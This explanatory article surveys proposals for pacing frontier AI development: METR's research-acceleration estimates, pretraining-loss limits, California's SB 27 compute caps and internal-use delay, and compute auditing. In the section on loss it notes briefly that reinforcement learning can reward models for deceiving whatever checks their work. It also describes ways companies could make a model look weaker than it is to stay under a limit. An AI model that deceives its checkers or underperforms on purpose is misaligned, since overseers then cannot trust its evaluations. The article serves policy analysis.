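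More chips or better ideas from people could also speed up progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

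Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind in its safety policy. The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

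Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a separate review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

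Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible reason, since rivals might copy its methods for accelerating research. But a legal limit based on the speed-up would then depend on evidence that only the company and its evaluators could see.

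The measure also lets a company choose a favourable method. METR's own estimate of the change in AECI growth ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, so analysts could report anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling. A company that wanted a low number could pick a faster baseline period or a different set of benchmarks.

### Pretraining loss

A regulator could look instead at the model that comes out of pretraining, before reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how well that model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability p, and the test text has N tokens, then

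loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3, or about 0.77. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.15, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

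OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts data, to compare models and set shared safety standards. In his view, most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. He proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

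Pachocki also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on code from the company's codebase that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Recent models are below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

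*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The new rate is based on less than a year of data. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change, but he notes that OpenAI switched to a different way of dividing text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this.

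A loss limit has one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in existing laws. If a new method reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the model still counts as equally advanced. Kaplan has reservations about loss but considers it a far better measure of capability than total training compute.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Kaplan's main objection is that large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable while hardly changing their loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures:

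| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, although their losses differ by 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower in capability. Regulators who ranked these models by loss alone would have worried most about GPT-4.5.

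OpenAI's own curve supports the objection. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and differ little in loss. If governments in 2023 had banned models with a loss much below GPT-4's, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress it made in those years.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this result carries over to closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

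Kaplan thinks this shift could be dangerous as well as ineffective. A company that couldn't improve its pretraining would have reason to use more reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for deceiving whatever checks its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, agrees that more reinforcement learning reliably makes alignment worse, but thinks Kaplan relies too heavily on Anthropic's alignment tests, which Kaplan calls only suggestive. Pachocki's proposal allows measurements other than loss, so Kaplan's objection applies most strongly to a limit on loss alone.

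### Making a model look worse than it is

A company under a loss limit would want its loss to look high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to every token containing Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such token in the test text makes the loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

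Auditors would notice that trick. A change in the tokens would be easier to defend. If a text has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss averages 0.80 per token, the total is 800. With longer tokens, the same text might have only 900 tokens. If the model predicts the text as a whole equally well, its loss per token rises to 0.89, close to GPT-4's level. A regulator could prevent this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. It would be harder to judge a company that trained its model to predict several tokens at once, or on data that happened to worsen the score.

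Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to recover any ability the company has hidden. Kaplan points out that companies can game capability indices too, but at greater cost, because a model that deliberately does badly on many useful tasks is harder to sell.

A cap could also create what Larsen and colleagues call overhang, where researchers keep finding better training methods and save them for later. If the cap ended after a year, or one company broke it, a year's improvements could go into the next model at once. Thieves could also take the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit with a competent outside adjudicator, because the delay gives people time to prepare and governments could relax the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on training methods as well.

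### California's SB 27

The most developed legal proposal, California's SB 27, limits research more directly. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, called the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories.

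The bill's strictest rules apply to a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. From 1 April 2027, such a company would face two restrictions, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*:

- **A compute cap.** The company could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
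- **A delay before internal use.** For a set period after a frontier model's weights last changed, the company could train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. It couldn't use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its designs or training methods.

The bill does not yet give the percentage or the length of the delay. From July 2027, California's emergency services office could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

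The cap avoids Kaplan's objection to loss limits, because reinforcement learning uses compute and would count towards the cap. The delay addresses the feedback loop by preventing a new model from immediately helping to build its successor, though the model could start helping customers at once.

The main weakness is that both restrictions exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If the delay is nine months, as Lifland and colleagues suggested in August, and training methods become six times as efficient each year, efficiency would improve by a factor of about 3.8 during the delay. A company could train a new model with just under 10^25 FLOP and use it for research immediately. That model would match a nine-month-old one trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, the new model might be nearly as useful as the older ones the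 company was allowed to use. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

The same exemption affects the spending test, which counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that moved enough experiments to smaller models might fall below $1 billion and escape the cap altogether. Start-ups could also use the large developers' newest models for AI research without delay, and the start-ups' discoveries might then reach those developers.

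A percentage cap also allows more research compute as a company buys more chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example disclosure in which 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research. Cutting that share to 20% would reduce research compute to less than a third of its former level. But if the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, its research compute would return to the old level in about ten months. The state would have to keep lowering the cap. According to Focal News, it could adjust the cap every quarter.

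Another bill, SB 11, would go further and impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI as part of the legislative package.

### Checking where the compute goes

An inspector can count a company's chips fairly easily but can't tell from the outside what they are computing. Dean and Larsen propose an accounting system:

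1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or account responsible and the code, data or model involved.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which jobs improve capabilities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
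4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something else.
5. An outside auditor checks the result.

Classification is the hardest step. An experiment on how to monitor models might also reveal how to train them better, and a company has a strong reason to label it as safety research. A company could also run experiments on chips it hasn't declared. Some customers don't let an AI company keep their conversations, so auditors couldn't read them to check whether a supposed customer was really doing research for the company.

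Dean and Larsen consider the basic audit too weak to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 20% might be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported.

SB 27 would be easier to game than this system, because it counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company splits identical chips evenly between research and serving customers, and the customer chips use a simpler number format that allows twice as many operations per second. Research then uses half the chip time but accounts for only a third of the operations. Counting chip-hours, as Dean and Larsen do, avoids this problem.

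In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a way to reduce the need for classification. A company would have to use, for example, 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all code and output from the safety work. It could still disguise capabilities research as safety research, but its competitors would get the results too.

### Anthropic's own delay

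Some companies have begun to limit their own pace of development. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This 14-day wait is a short, voluntary version of the delay in SB 27.

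The six-week delay to Anthropic's large training run will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues and the run can use any better methods it produces. Other companies have also not stopped. A pause in one activity at one company is a weak test of pacing, though it does give Anthropic's security and alignment staff six more weeks before training starts.

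Another rule, suggested by Dwarkesh Patel, would require a company to release a model to the public before using it for its own AI research. Nobody could then gain from a secret lead. Mowshowitz sympathises but fears perverse incentives. One foreseeable problem is that a company eager to use a dangerous model internally would have a new reason to release it early.

### Foreign rivals

A limit on AI development in one country may let another catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse methods and models to steal.

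This would reduce the problem but not remove it. Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 might, quite optimistically, slow development by about a year. Kapoor and Narayanan say the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a year's slowdown could erase the American lead unless foreign progress slowed by nearly as much. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues regard domestic limits as a step towards an international agreement and want governments to move to one as early as possible.

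Federal law could be another obstacle. Newsweek notes that the House draft, which would override state laws on AI development, could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements.

### Enforcement and timing

SB 27 would require companies to publish regular reports on their compute use and their models' abilities, but the reports would not need independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. The regulator would have no power to audit companies in the meantime. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and fines. The maximum fine for each violation would be $1 million a day or an unspecified percentage of global revenue a day, whichever is greater. At $1 million a day, a single violation would cost $365 million a year. That might not deter a company that spends billions on research, so deterrence would depend heavily on the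 percentage.

Dean and Larsen think companies should make their disclosures through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and moving to financial reports as soon as possible. Executives who could face liability for a false figure would have good reason to check it themselves, even before outside auditors arrived.

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 but fear that it will do too little, too late. One of them gives May 2027 as a median estimate for when an AI system will outperform human AI researchers, and the others expect it later that year. If they are right, a cap that starts in April would have little time to work. Mowshowitz supports the bill for a similar reason but says he would not have supported it a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.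 People who expect slower progress, such as Ege Erdil, have more reason to fix the loopholes before passing anything.

Opinions within the companies differ. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both SB 27 and AB 1, the companion bill on developers' duties. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its percentage caps.

### Slowing useful abilities too

Pretraining improves nearly all of a model's abilities at once, so a limit on loss or research compute would slow progress in medicine and mathematics as well as in hacking. Supporters see this breadth as partly an advantage, because the state doesn't have to predict which dangerous ability will come next. But everyone who would have used the harmless abilities would be worse off. SB 27 would not cover a company that trains only specialised protein models, regardless of what it designed with them.

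Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and a company with strong evidence of safety could keep improving its models. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer but less efficient training methods, which a cap on compute does not give them. Lifland and colleagues admit that such estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them.

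For example, a rule could require a company to keep existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, below 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a total risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%.
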